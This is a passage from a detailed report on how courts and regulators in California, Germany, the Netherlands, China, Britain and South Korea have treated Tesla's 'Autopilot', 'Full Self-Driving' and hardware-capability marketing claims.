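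The argument about "capability" may have helped Tesla with the DMV, but it is awkward for the company elsewhere. If the name meant that a car would drive itself after software updates, Tesla was promising almost the same thing as in its hardware claim, and owners with HW3 cannot get what was promised. That meaning also matches the "update only" reading of the hardware claim, in which the car needs new software but no new parts. Tesla's lawyers were interpreting the product name, not the hardware claim, so their argument is not an admission about how buyers read the claim. But Tesla would struggle to call that reading unreasonable after telling a judge it was the natural meaning of nearly identical words.

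### How Judge Cox read the names

Cox held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and sent the DMV a proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* gives the fullest account of her reasoning. She considered Tesla's marketing and surveys that asked people who had seen it whether they thought a Tesla could drive itself. The DMV therefore had consumer evidence that the owners suing Tesla did not yet have, because their marketing expert had not run a survey.

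She treated the two names differently. She found that "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", because it can refer to an aircraft system that still needs a pilot. But she said it belonged to a "long but unlawful tradition" of choosing ambiguous words that mislead buyers while allowing the seller to deny it. She found that a reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's constant attention.

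She was harsher about "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. The Daily Dot quotes her conclusion that the belief the name encouraged was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter". A Tesla could not do all the driving, and the law still held the driver responsible.

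Tesla said the sentence about trips with no action required described what it intended to build. Cox rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense. Her reasoning is relevant to Tesla's newer wording, because the company told shareholders in October 2025 that every car it delivers "is designed for autonomy". Cox evidently thought a customer would take "designed" to describe the product, so the word may protect Tesla less than it seems to, at least in advertisements.

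Her approach to tense would also count against the hardware sentence, which was in the present tense and did not even include the word "designed". But she would still have had to find that the hardware was inadequate, and the DMV had not charged Tesla with that.

### A lighter penalty and a changed name

Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to expect the company to stop misrepresenting its cars without a suspension. She refused to order restitution, because the case had not established how much anyone had lost and working it out would be impractical. Owners who had paid thousands of dollars for the package therefore received no compensation, although the DMV won.

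On 16 December 2025 the agency adopted her findings and reduced the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence, which would have halted production at Fremont. It would suspend the dealer's licence for 30 days only if Tesla did not address its use of "Autopilot" within 60 days. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) put the delay at 90 days, to give Tesla time to appeal or comply. Electrek later reported a deadline of 14 February 2026, which fits the DMV's figure.

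Tesla met the deadline. In January it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. The California DMV confirmed on 17 February, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that the company no longer used the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state.

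Electrek argues that Tesla rebuilt its driver-assistance business around the order and tried to make this look like a strategic choice. Ending Autopilot steered owners towards the FSD package, which costs extra, and Tesla stopped offering that package as a one-time purchase on the day the DMV's deadline expired. But the order did not require Tesla to change how it charged, and the company had its own reasons to prefer subscriptions.

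Cox had found "Autopilot" ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving Capability" plainly false, yet Tesla had to give up only "Autopilot". It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted that as a sufficient correction. Cox had thought it would be no burden for Tesla to make clearer that its cars do not drive themselves.

The agency's acceptance of "(Supervised)" does not strictly contradict its earlier view that a disclaimer did not fix the problem, because a word inside the name is harder to miss than a disclaimer lower on the page. In the British survey of March 2025, however, adding the word made people only slightly more likely to know that the driver must pay full attention.

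The DMV brought its charges under older rules, which forbid licensed carmakers and dealers to publish untrue or misleading advertisements. Electrek reports that during the case, the California legislature passed a law aimed specifically at carmakers who make their cars sound more autonomous than they are. This appears to be the rule on Level 2 names in Section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code. Under that rule, the DMV does not have to argue that general advertising law applies to a product name, though the rule arguably does not cover the hardware claim.

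### How the buyers' lawsuit narrowed

Five owners, including LoSavio, sued Tesla in September 2022 in separate cases that the court then combined. They alleged broken warranties, fraud, negligence and breaches of California's consumer laws. The court dismissed their first joint complaint but let them rewrite it, and sent one group of owners to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial.

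On 15 May 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the warranty claims but let the owners pursue their other claims where these relied on the hardware claim, which she calls the "Hardware Statement", or on the promise that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. She also dismissed claims that Tesla had falsely promised self-driving at some "unspecified time". *Stay ADvised* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the owners had not alleged that Tesla promised full autonomy by a particular date, or that it knew a date to be unrealistic.

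This ruling made the hardware claim the centre of the case. It is difficult to sue a company for saying that its software will arrive one day, since it may still arrive. But a claim that the car already has the necessary equipment was either true or false on the day the customer paid.

LoSavio then asked to represent other buyers in a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many with the same complaint. A judge must first certify the class. If the class is seeking money, the judge must find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified three classes.

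| Class | Members | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-arbitration | People who paid for the FSD package between 20 October 2016 and 19 May 2017 | Money |
| Arbitration opt-out | People who paid for it between 19 May 2017 and 31 July 2024 and had opted out of arbitration | Money |
| Injunction | Members of either class who would like to buy the package in future but cannot rely on Tesla's advertising | An order that Tesla stop making the hardware claim until its cars can drive themselves |

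They all had to live in California or have bought or leased the car there. Lin took the earliest and latest dates from the history of Tesla's Autopilot web page. The earliest archived copy dated from 20 October 2016, and Tesla removed the hardware sentence in August 2024.

Tesla said nobody had shown it was still making the claim. Lin replied that a company that stops a practice during a lawsuit must make it "absolutely clear" that the practice will not return, and that Tesla had not ruled out that it or Musk would repeat the claim. Her caution looks justified, since Musk made much the same claim about HW4 fifteen months later.

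California law generally gives a misled buyer the difference between the price and the value of what they received. If someone paid $12,000 for the package in 2022 and a jury valued its driver-assistance features at a hypothetical $5,000, the buyer would recover $7,000. The owners want the whole price back because they say the package was worth nothing. Lin held only that the court could work out the value for all the buyers at once, and did not choose between the two amounts.

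### Why the disclaimers did not defeat the claim

Tesla told Lin that its disclaimers had corrected any false impression. Under earlier case law, an explicit sign or spoken advice can "negate" a misleading statement for the customers who saw or heard it. If only some customers had been warned this way, the class would split.

Lin held that Tesla's disclaimers did not negate the hardware claim for anyone. A buyer could accept that self-driving had to wait for validation and regulatory approval and still believe that the car had all the hardware it needed. The manuals and contracts, which called the technology driver assistance, described only what the car could do at the time.

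The sentence about approval may even have helped the owners. Tesla argued that thousands of buyers, including LoSavio, had sued too late. The owners replied that the time limit should not run while a buyer has no reason to suspect a problem, or while the seller's conduct discourages them from suing. Lin noted that the Autopilot page had mentioned regulatory approval throughout both periods, and asked whether this had "lulled" buyers into thinking that regulators, not engineering, were causing the delay, when Tesla had apparently never applied for approval in California.

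She found that whether buyers had been lulled was a question common to all of them, so one trial could answer it, but she did not find that any of them had been. In the DMV's case, Cox also noted that Tesla's marketing suggested only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

A disclaimer helped Tesla more in a separate lawsuit by investors, who accused the company and Musk of overstating the safety of its driving technology. The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Tesla on 2 December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a decision that does not set a precedent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges noted that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". They said a fair reading of Musk's claims was that a driver with the technology was safer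 than a driver without it, not that the technology was safer than a human.

The two rulings are compatible. The need for an attentive driver is directly relevant to the investors' complaint about how safely the cars drove with the technology in use, but it has no bearing on whether a car's computer is powerful enough for software that Tesla has yet to release.

### Did every buyer see the sentence?

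The court decided the appeal on exposure, meaning whether the buyers had seen the hardware claim. Someone who never saw an advertisement cannot have relied on it. A class representative has to prove exposure for the whole group without questioning each member. Courts generally allow this when the claim is on a product label, which every shopper encounters, or in an advertising campaign so large that almost nobody in the class could have missed it.

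Tesla's case fit neither situation neatly, since the company used no conventional advertising. Lin compared the Autopilot page to a label because she thought almost everyone about to spend thousands of dollars on the package would have read it. Courts infer that shoppers read a label when the chance is high enough, even though some do not.

Tesla responded that the Autopilot page drew a "sliver" of its site's traffic. About 14,000 people opened the page in December 2019, roughly one in 800 visitors to the site. Lin thought the relevant number was how many buyers of the package had seen the page.

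The figures do not settle that question for either side. If, hypothetically, 2,000 people bought the package that month, all of them might have been among the 14,000 visitors, or only 500. The count also omitted people who were browsing privately or blocking advertisements. Lin correctly found the numbers "consistent with" exposure of the whole class, but they are also consistent with exposure of a much smaller part of it.

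She found that Musk's promise of a cross-country drive failed the same test. He had made it at one press conference and in three Twitter posts, and there was no evidence that it had ever appeared on Tesla's website. The May 2019 post drew only about 2,300 responses, though he now has over 200 million followers. So a buyer like LoSavio, who says the promise helped persuade him, could not sue over it on behalf of others.

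The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear Tesla's appeal against certification before the case went any further, and Lin paused the lawsuit on 5 January 2026 (Mealey's, *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). The owners' lawyers told the appeals court that the evidence supported an inference of exposure (Mealey's, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims*, 2026).

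The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made the most developed public argument on Tesla's side in its *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) and the attached brief. The Chamber argued that courts may infer exposure only when customers could not have avoided the statement. Lin had accepted that people could order the package without opening the Autopilot page. They could hear about the features from Tesla showroom staff and buy the package for what it did at the time. Such buyers would be entitled to nothing if they sued individually, and identifying them would require asking each class member what they had read.

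The Chamber has an interest in a strict rule because its members are often sued in class actions, but the showroom buyer is a real difficulty for the comparison with labels. A shopper holding a product has the label in front of them, while a car buyer has to go and find the web page. Lin's inference still seems right about most people, since few would pay $8,000 or $12,000 for an option without reading the seller's description. That may not be enough, however, when the court has to treat every member of the class as having seen the same sentence.

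### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 16 October 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges, Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress, threw out the class certification. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that they saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before paying. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* likewise attributes the decision to a lack of proof that all class members saw the same statement on Tesla's website.

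The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, whether a reasonable buyer would have found it misleading, or whether it mattered to people's decisions. LoSavio's own claims survive, and the case goes back to Lin. The buyers' lawyers said the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here", meaning the importance of the hardware claim to Tesla's marketing.

In practice, the ruling could still end most of the claims. Lin had found that class members had little reason to sue alone, because each had lost relatively little and litigation was expensive. LoSavio paid $8,000 for his two packages, and his lawyers have already used three expert witnesses. Buyers in the "Windows Vista Capable" lawsuit were in the same position after the judge broke up their class.

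The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to take up the case and clarify the standard for certifying classes in deceptive-advertising lawsuits, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Appeals courts grant few such requests, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

### The buyers who signed away a trial

Even before the appeal, the classes left out many of Tesla's customers, because its purchase agreements had included an arbitration clause since May 2017. A buyer bound by the clause takes disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Buyers could opt out by mailing Tesla a letter within 30 days with their name, the car's identification number and a statement that they were opting out.

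That deadline suits disputes over visible defects better than disputes over the hardware claim, because a customer who bought the package in 2018 had a month to decide whether to keep the right to sue over software that Tesla had not yet written. Most customers probably never sent the letter, but the public version of Lin's order redacts the number who did.

David Waller, the Kentucky owner, bought his Model S at the end of June 2020 and opted out a week later. In June 2026 his lawyers, Migliaccio & Rathod, filed a new lawsuit in the same federal court on behalf of buyers across the country whose cars have HW3 or earlier hardware. Musk said in April 2026, too late for Lin's order, that HW3 cannot drive unsupervised. Quoting that statement should make it much easier for the lawyers to prove that the hardware claim was false.

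Exposure will be harder to prove. The complaint says that when Waller decided to buy, he had read the page where he ordered the car, an article in Car and Driver and 13 articles on Electrek. It does not list the Autopilot page. This fits Lin's view that news coverage spread Tesla's message to people who had not read the hardware sentence itself, but Tesla can also point to Waller as a buyer who formed his beliefs from different pages than LoSavio did. Waller's proposed class is also wider than Lin's, since it includes people who bought a car but not the FSD package. Lin's inference that buyers had read the Autopilot page depended on their having paid thousands of dollars for what it described.

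## What have regulators and courts outside the United States required?

Outside the United States, authorities have mostly objected to the names Tesla gives its driver assistance, and Tesla now sells the FSD package as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and mainland China. In 2020, a Munich court banned the phrase "full potential for autonomous driving", in the foreign ruling closest to the hardware claim. The judges thought buyers would expect a car that already had the necessary equipment or needed only small upgrades. Tesla later won most of its appeal. In October 2026, a Seoul court ruled against South Korean owners who wanted refunds for features they had not received.

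### "Full potential for autonomous driving"

In 2019 Tesla's website offered German Model 3 buyers an optional package called "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren", or "full potential for autonomous driving". Tesla listed motorway navigation, automatic parking and a function that brought the parked car to its owner, with the comment "Unbelievable, but true!" It promised automatic driving in towns "by the end of the year".

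The Wettbewerbszentrale, a private association that German industry sponsors to police unfair competition, warned Tesla about the page in July 2019 and sued in October. The Munich regional court (LG München I) ruled for the association in *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020). The published text does not name the parties, but JD Supra's *Palo Alto, we have a problem* does.

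German unfair competition law forbids misleading statements about a product's essential characteristics if they could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make. As under the FTC's test, nobody has to prove that an advertisement fooled a customer. The court asked how an average, reasonably well-informed buyer would understand the page. It expected such a buyer to read carefully, because cars are expensive and the customer must accept or decline each package while ordering.

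Even so, the judges thought careful buyers would misunderstand "potential". Some would think the car could already drive itself. Others would think it had the basic technical equipment for Level 5 and needed only minor upgrades, with little further work or expense. The judges also saw a risk that buyers would think only regulators were preventing self-driving.

The expectation of minor upgrades is slightly broader than the "update only" reading of the hardware claim, because the court also had in mind components that someone could retrofit without much effort. A new computer that a workshop plugs in might count as a minor upgrade, but HW3 owners would need a new computer and a full set of new cameras, which together probably would not.

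The judges decided what the words meant from their own understanding, reasoning that they were potential customers themselves, and did not survey anyone. Tesla submitted a survey in which 98% of participants did not associate "Autopilot" with a fully autonomous car. This was probably the 2016 survey of German owners that Tesla had used before to defend the name. The court gave it no weight because every participant drove a Tesla. The judgment is therefore the judges' opinion of how buyers would read the wording, and it provides no evidence of how many read it that way.

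In its reply to the lawsuit, Tesla defended itself partly by repeating the hardware claim. It said that the cars' cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar gave the computer a far more precise picture of the surroundings than human senses could, and that this equipment already made the cars able, in principle, to drive entirely by themselves. It also argued that no customer would take the phrase to mean that the cars could drive fully autonomously. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, and the first now looks wrong given what Musk has since admitted about HW3, the newest computer in any Tesla at the time.

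The court relied on two undisputed facts without examining the equipment: the system was Level 2, and the features Tesla had promised for the end of 2019 had not arrived. It added that German traffic law had no rules for driverless cars. But if buyers thought the car needed only a small upgrade to drive itself, its being Level 2 in 2019 did not prove them wrong. That would have required evidence that the upgrade was not small, an engineering question that California's DMV also avoided.

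### Why the small print failed in Munich

At the bottom of the order page, Tesla stated that the functions "currently activated" needed active supervision and did not allow autonomous operation. It said autonomous functions would first need billions of kilometres of driving to prove that they were far more reliable than a human, as well as legal approval, which might take longer depending on the "Rechtsprechung" (case law).

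That last word means court decisions. It was probably a mistranslation of "jurisdiction", which appears in the American version of the qualifier. The judges took it literally and objected that it made approval look like it was up to the courts, which it isn't in Germany.

More importantly, the court objected that a reader could not tell which functions were "currently activated", or whether these already included some of the autonomous ones. It held that a correction must be clearer when the product is expensive and a misunderstanding could endanger people. Tesla's other warnings, in the manual, on the car's screen and at the handover, came after the purchase, so they could not correct an impression that had helped to sell the car.

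Judge Lin in California rejected Tesla's disclaimers because they did not contradict the hardware claim. The Munich judges thought a buyer could not work out what the words meant.

The court ordered Tesla to stop using the phrases on the order page, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Tesla also had to pay €299.60 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. Customers received nothing, because the association had not sued for compensation.

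### How Tesla kept the phrase

In October 2021 Munich's higher regional court reversed most of the ruling. Basic Thinking (2022) reports that the judges rejected a ban on "Autopilot" because visitors to Tesla's website understood that the cars could not drive autonomously in Germany and were not allowed to. The association won on a few phrases, including the one about automatic driving in towns, but Tesla had already removed them from its site.

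The Wettbewerbszentrale then asked the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, for permission to appeal. The court refused on 28 July 2022, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany*, so Tesla could go on using "full potential for autonomous driving". The refusal made the Munich decision final without the top court hearing the case, though some headlines presented it as a ruling by that court in Tesla's favour.

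The appeal court's reasoning, as reported in the press, addresses one of the two misunderstandings the lower court found, that a Tesla can already drive itself. Visitors who know it cannot may still think that it has the equipment and needs only an upgrade. Knowing that the car cannot drive itself today may even make "potential" more persuasive to them, since the word is about the future.

*Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* (Loveday, 2022) reports that, as a result of the appeal, Tesla must give an expected date when it advertises a coming feature. Phrases such as "coming soon" or "by the end of the year" are not enough. This would let customers see when Tesla missed a date for promised software. It would not help them check the hardware sentence, which needed no date because it did not announce a feature.

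### German buyers who sued over faults

A German customer can also sue because the car does not work properly, without arguing about the advertisement. One woman ordered a Model X in December 2016 for €112,000, plus €5,500 for Autopilot, and went to court in Munich after repeated problems. A technical report found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles and sometimes braked for no reason, which the court thought could cause a "massive hazard" in city traffic. In 2022 it ordered Tesla to pay back $101,000, most of what she had spent.

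Tesla argued that Autopilot was not designed for city traffic, but the court said drivers could not be expected to keep switching it on and off as the surroundings changed, because that would distract them. The buyer proved a fault in the features she had and recovered far more than the California owners are asking for.

Later German buyers may find this harder. In *Widerrufsbelehrung, Verbrauchsgüterkauf, Nacherfüllungsverlangen, Rücktritt, Mangelhaftigkeit, arglistige Täuschung, Annahmeverzug* (2025), the appeal court OLG Bamberg considered a car whose Autopilot, automatic parking and automatic wipers were defective, and held that faults in digital functions let a buyer cancel only the digital part of the contract. On that view, a buyer whose FSD package never works as promised could get back the price of the package but would have to keep the car.

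The hardware claim might be an exception, because an owner could argue that a computer too weak for the promised software is a fault in the car rather than in a digital function. The Bamberg case was about functions that worked badly, so it doesn't settle this question.

### The Dutch approval

European authorities objected to Tesla's names long before 2026. In October 2016, Germany's motor transport authority wrote a letter calling "Autopilot" a "misleading term", according to a German newspaper report cited by Reuters (2016), but Tesla kept the name. By 2026 the authorities had a stronger position because Tesla needed something from them.

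A carmaker in the European Union must get approval before putting a system on the road, whereas an American maker certifies its own cars and the regulator checks afterwards. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the FSD package for use in the Netherlands. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) called this the first regulatory approval for the technology in Europe. The package falls under UN Regulation No. 171, the international rules for driver assistance that steers and controls speed under human supervision, according to Electrek (2026).

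RDW said that a vehicle with the FSD Supervised system it had approved "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take hold of it immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free, and the car temporarily disables the system if they keep ignoring its warnings. RDW also warned that the European and American versions are not comparable, so American figures and videos are a poor guide to what a Dutch owner will get.

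In the same explanation, RDW called the product by Tesla's name, "Full Self Driving Supervised", a few lines from the words "not self-driving". The reasons it gave for approval concerned how the system drives and how it monitors the driver. That is a sensible focus for an engineering authority, but it meant that a system could pass a year and a half of testing on tracks and public roads under a name that RDW then had to contradict.

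The approval drew criticism. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wrote to RDW six days later. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argued that the system appeared to do more than even the forthcoming amendments to the UN regulation provided for. In June the Dutch infrastructure minister had to explain the approval to parliament, and RDW then described its data in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

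### "Tesla Assisted Driving"

RDW has to apply to the European Commission and win a majority in a committee of the member states for the approval to cover the whole European Union. This gave Germany some leverage. On 6 October 2026 its Transport Ministry said in a statement that the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" was misleading, because the system does not take over all of the driving. Lambert reports that Tesla had already offered a new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", in September talks with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger.

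The two sides also agreed to limit how far the car can exceed the detected speed limit. The Dutch version reportedly allowed up to 50%, and Germany will support 10%. In return, Bilger said he wanted drivers across the EU to be able to use the system as soon as possible.

Tesla's European websites switched to the new name within days, while its American site kept the old one. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) attributes the change to Tesla's wish for regulatory approval. Europe therefore got a plain name through bargaining, after a regulator's demand and a lawsuit had failed to secure one over the previous decade.

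Lambert found few other changes on the German page. Tesla still told customers that the car would drive them "almost anywhere" under active supervision. It still called the system seven times safer than human drivers, comparing it with an estimated American average. The page ended with a section promoting Tesla's robotaxis, headed "The future is autonomous".

The ministry objected that the system does not do all the driving now, and the name "Assisted Driving" answers that objection. But a customer who reads the whole page, including that last section, could still conclude that the car on sale will one day drive itself. If Tesla put the old hardware sentence back, the new name would still be accurate and the ministry's stated objection would not apply.

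### Three names in China

Tesla has changed the name more often in mainland China. It first sold the system there under a Chinese name that translates as "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving", then dropped "FSD". By May 2026 it was calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China*. China therefore had the plain name about five months before Europe.

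Electrek thinks Tesla wanted to avoid the attention of Chinese regulators, which it considers stricter than American ones. This is plausible, though Electrek cites no order against the company. The contrast with Hong Kong supports this explanation, since Hong Kong makes its own traffic laws and Tesla's English-language site there still called the product "Full Self-Driving".

Tesla also kept selling the package outright in China after it had moved to subscriptions elsewhere. A one-time price might still encourage customers to pay for future software, even though the new name no longer does.

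Ten Chinese owners have filed a joint lawsuit seeking refunds and damages of three times the price of the package or of the whole car, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026).

### Britain's protected words

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. It also creates marketing offences that restrict how sellers may describe all other vehicles.

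Ministers can list words and symbols that businesses may use only for authorised vehicles. Breaking this restriction is an offence, but the restriction has no effect until ministers make the list. It is also an offence to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse its users about whether it can drive itself safely and legally on the road. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to protect, and the Ipsos survey was part of its research.

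The list could incidentally cover hardware claims. If it includes "self-driving", a seller who advertises "full self-driving hardware" in an unauthorised car uses the protected word, whatever the sentence as a whole means, and nobody would need to prove that the cameras or computer were inadequate. A seller might avoid the offence by writing that the car "has every part it will ever need", which makes the same promise without the word.

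The confusion offence looks better suited to such a sentence because it does not depend on particular words, but it concerns whether a vehicle can drive itself. A buyer with the "update only" reading knows that the car cannot do so yet and is mistaken about what it will be able to do later. A prosecutor would have to argue that a false belief about what the equipment could do counts as confusion about the car's capability, which seems reasonable, but a court might reject it.

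### The owners who lost in Seoul

On 29 October 2026 the Seoul Central District Court rejected a lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds for the FSD package. Claims Journal reports 88 plaintiffs, while *买了FSD却不能用，韩国89名车主起诉特斯拉遭法院驳回* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports 89. Each claimed up to 9 million won, about $6,700. They sued in 2024, arguing that Tesla had sold the package in South Korea since March 2017 and had failed to deliver it within a reasonable time.

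The owners sued for breach of contract, arguing that Tesla had agreed to supply Level 5 automation. The court held that the package did not promise driving without human intervention. Tesla only had to add features as technology and regulators allowed, and buyers had known that some might take a long time. The court also noted that owners had received Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot functions, and that a recent update had brought traffic-light recognition and city driving to cars with HW3.

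The judge, Kim Seok-beom, described Tesla's duty as delivering the automated functions that were technically feasible within the law. Under this definition, Tesla would not have to supply a feature that a car's computer is too weak to run, so it would owe less to buyers whose cars had worse hardware. The judge may have meant what was feasible with the best available technology, not on a particular car's computer, but the reported wording doesn't make this clear.

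The owners' lawyer, Hwang Yoon Koo, said the court had got its facts wrong, because the package could not run properly on his clients' cars without new cameras and other parts. He also objected that the ruling made consumers bear the consequences when the seller could not get approval.

Regulation explains much of the delay in South Korea. Bryan Seo, an executive at Tesla Korea, told a parliamentary audit that only about 45,000 of the roughly 230,000 Teslas in the country could run the FSD package. A trade agreement lets owners of American-built cars use it, while Chinese-built cars need the government's permission. One owner could therefore have access to FSD while another with similar equipment does not.

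The court excused Tesla for delays that came from complying with regulations. This makes most sense for features that Tesla had ready but could not legally switch on. It makes much less sense for unsupervised driving on HW3, because regulatory approval could not have created that capability.

The South Korean owners lost on what the contract required Tesla to deliver. The reported reasons don't cover whether an advertisement gave them a false idea of the car's equipment, so the defeat also doesn't show that the hardware claim was harmless there.

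### Which rules reach a hardware claim?

In this table, a rule covers a hardware claim if it could apply to a statement about the car's equipment even when the system's name is accurate.

| Place | Words or conduct in dispute | Rule applied | What changed | Does it reach a hardware claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2020 to 2022 | "Autopilot" and "full potential for autonomous driving" | Unfair competition law | A ban, which the appeal court mostly reversed | Yes. The first court read "potential" as a statement about equipment |
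| Germany, 2022 and 2025 | Faulty driver assistance | Law on defective goods and digital products | A refund for one car; in the later case, cancellation of the digital part only | Perhaps, if a court treats a weak computer as a defect |
| Netherlands, 2026 | How the system drives and monitors the driver | Approval under UN Regulation No. 171 | Dutch drivers may use it, with full responsibility | RDW's assessment did not address one |
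| Germany and the EU, 2026 | "Full Self-Driving Supervised" | Negotiation over EU approval | "Tesla Assisted Driving" | No, only the name |
| Mainland China, by May 2026 | "FSD" and "Intelligent" | Tesla's own change, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention | "Tesla Assisted Driving" | No, only the name |
| Great Britain | Protected terms and confusing promotion | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Consultation on the terms in 2025 | Probably, if the claim uses a protected term; otherwise arguable |
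| South Korea, 2026 | Undelivered features of the FSD package | Contract law | Nothing; the owners lost | Not on the court's reading of the contract |
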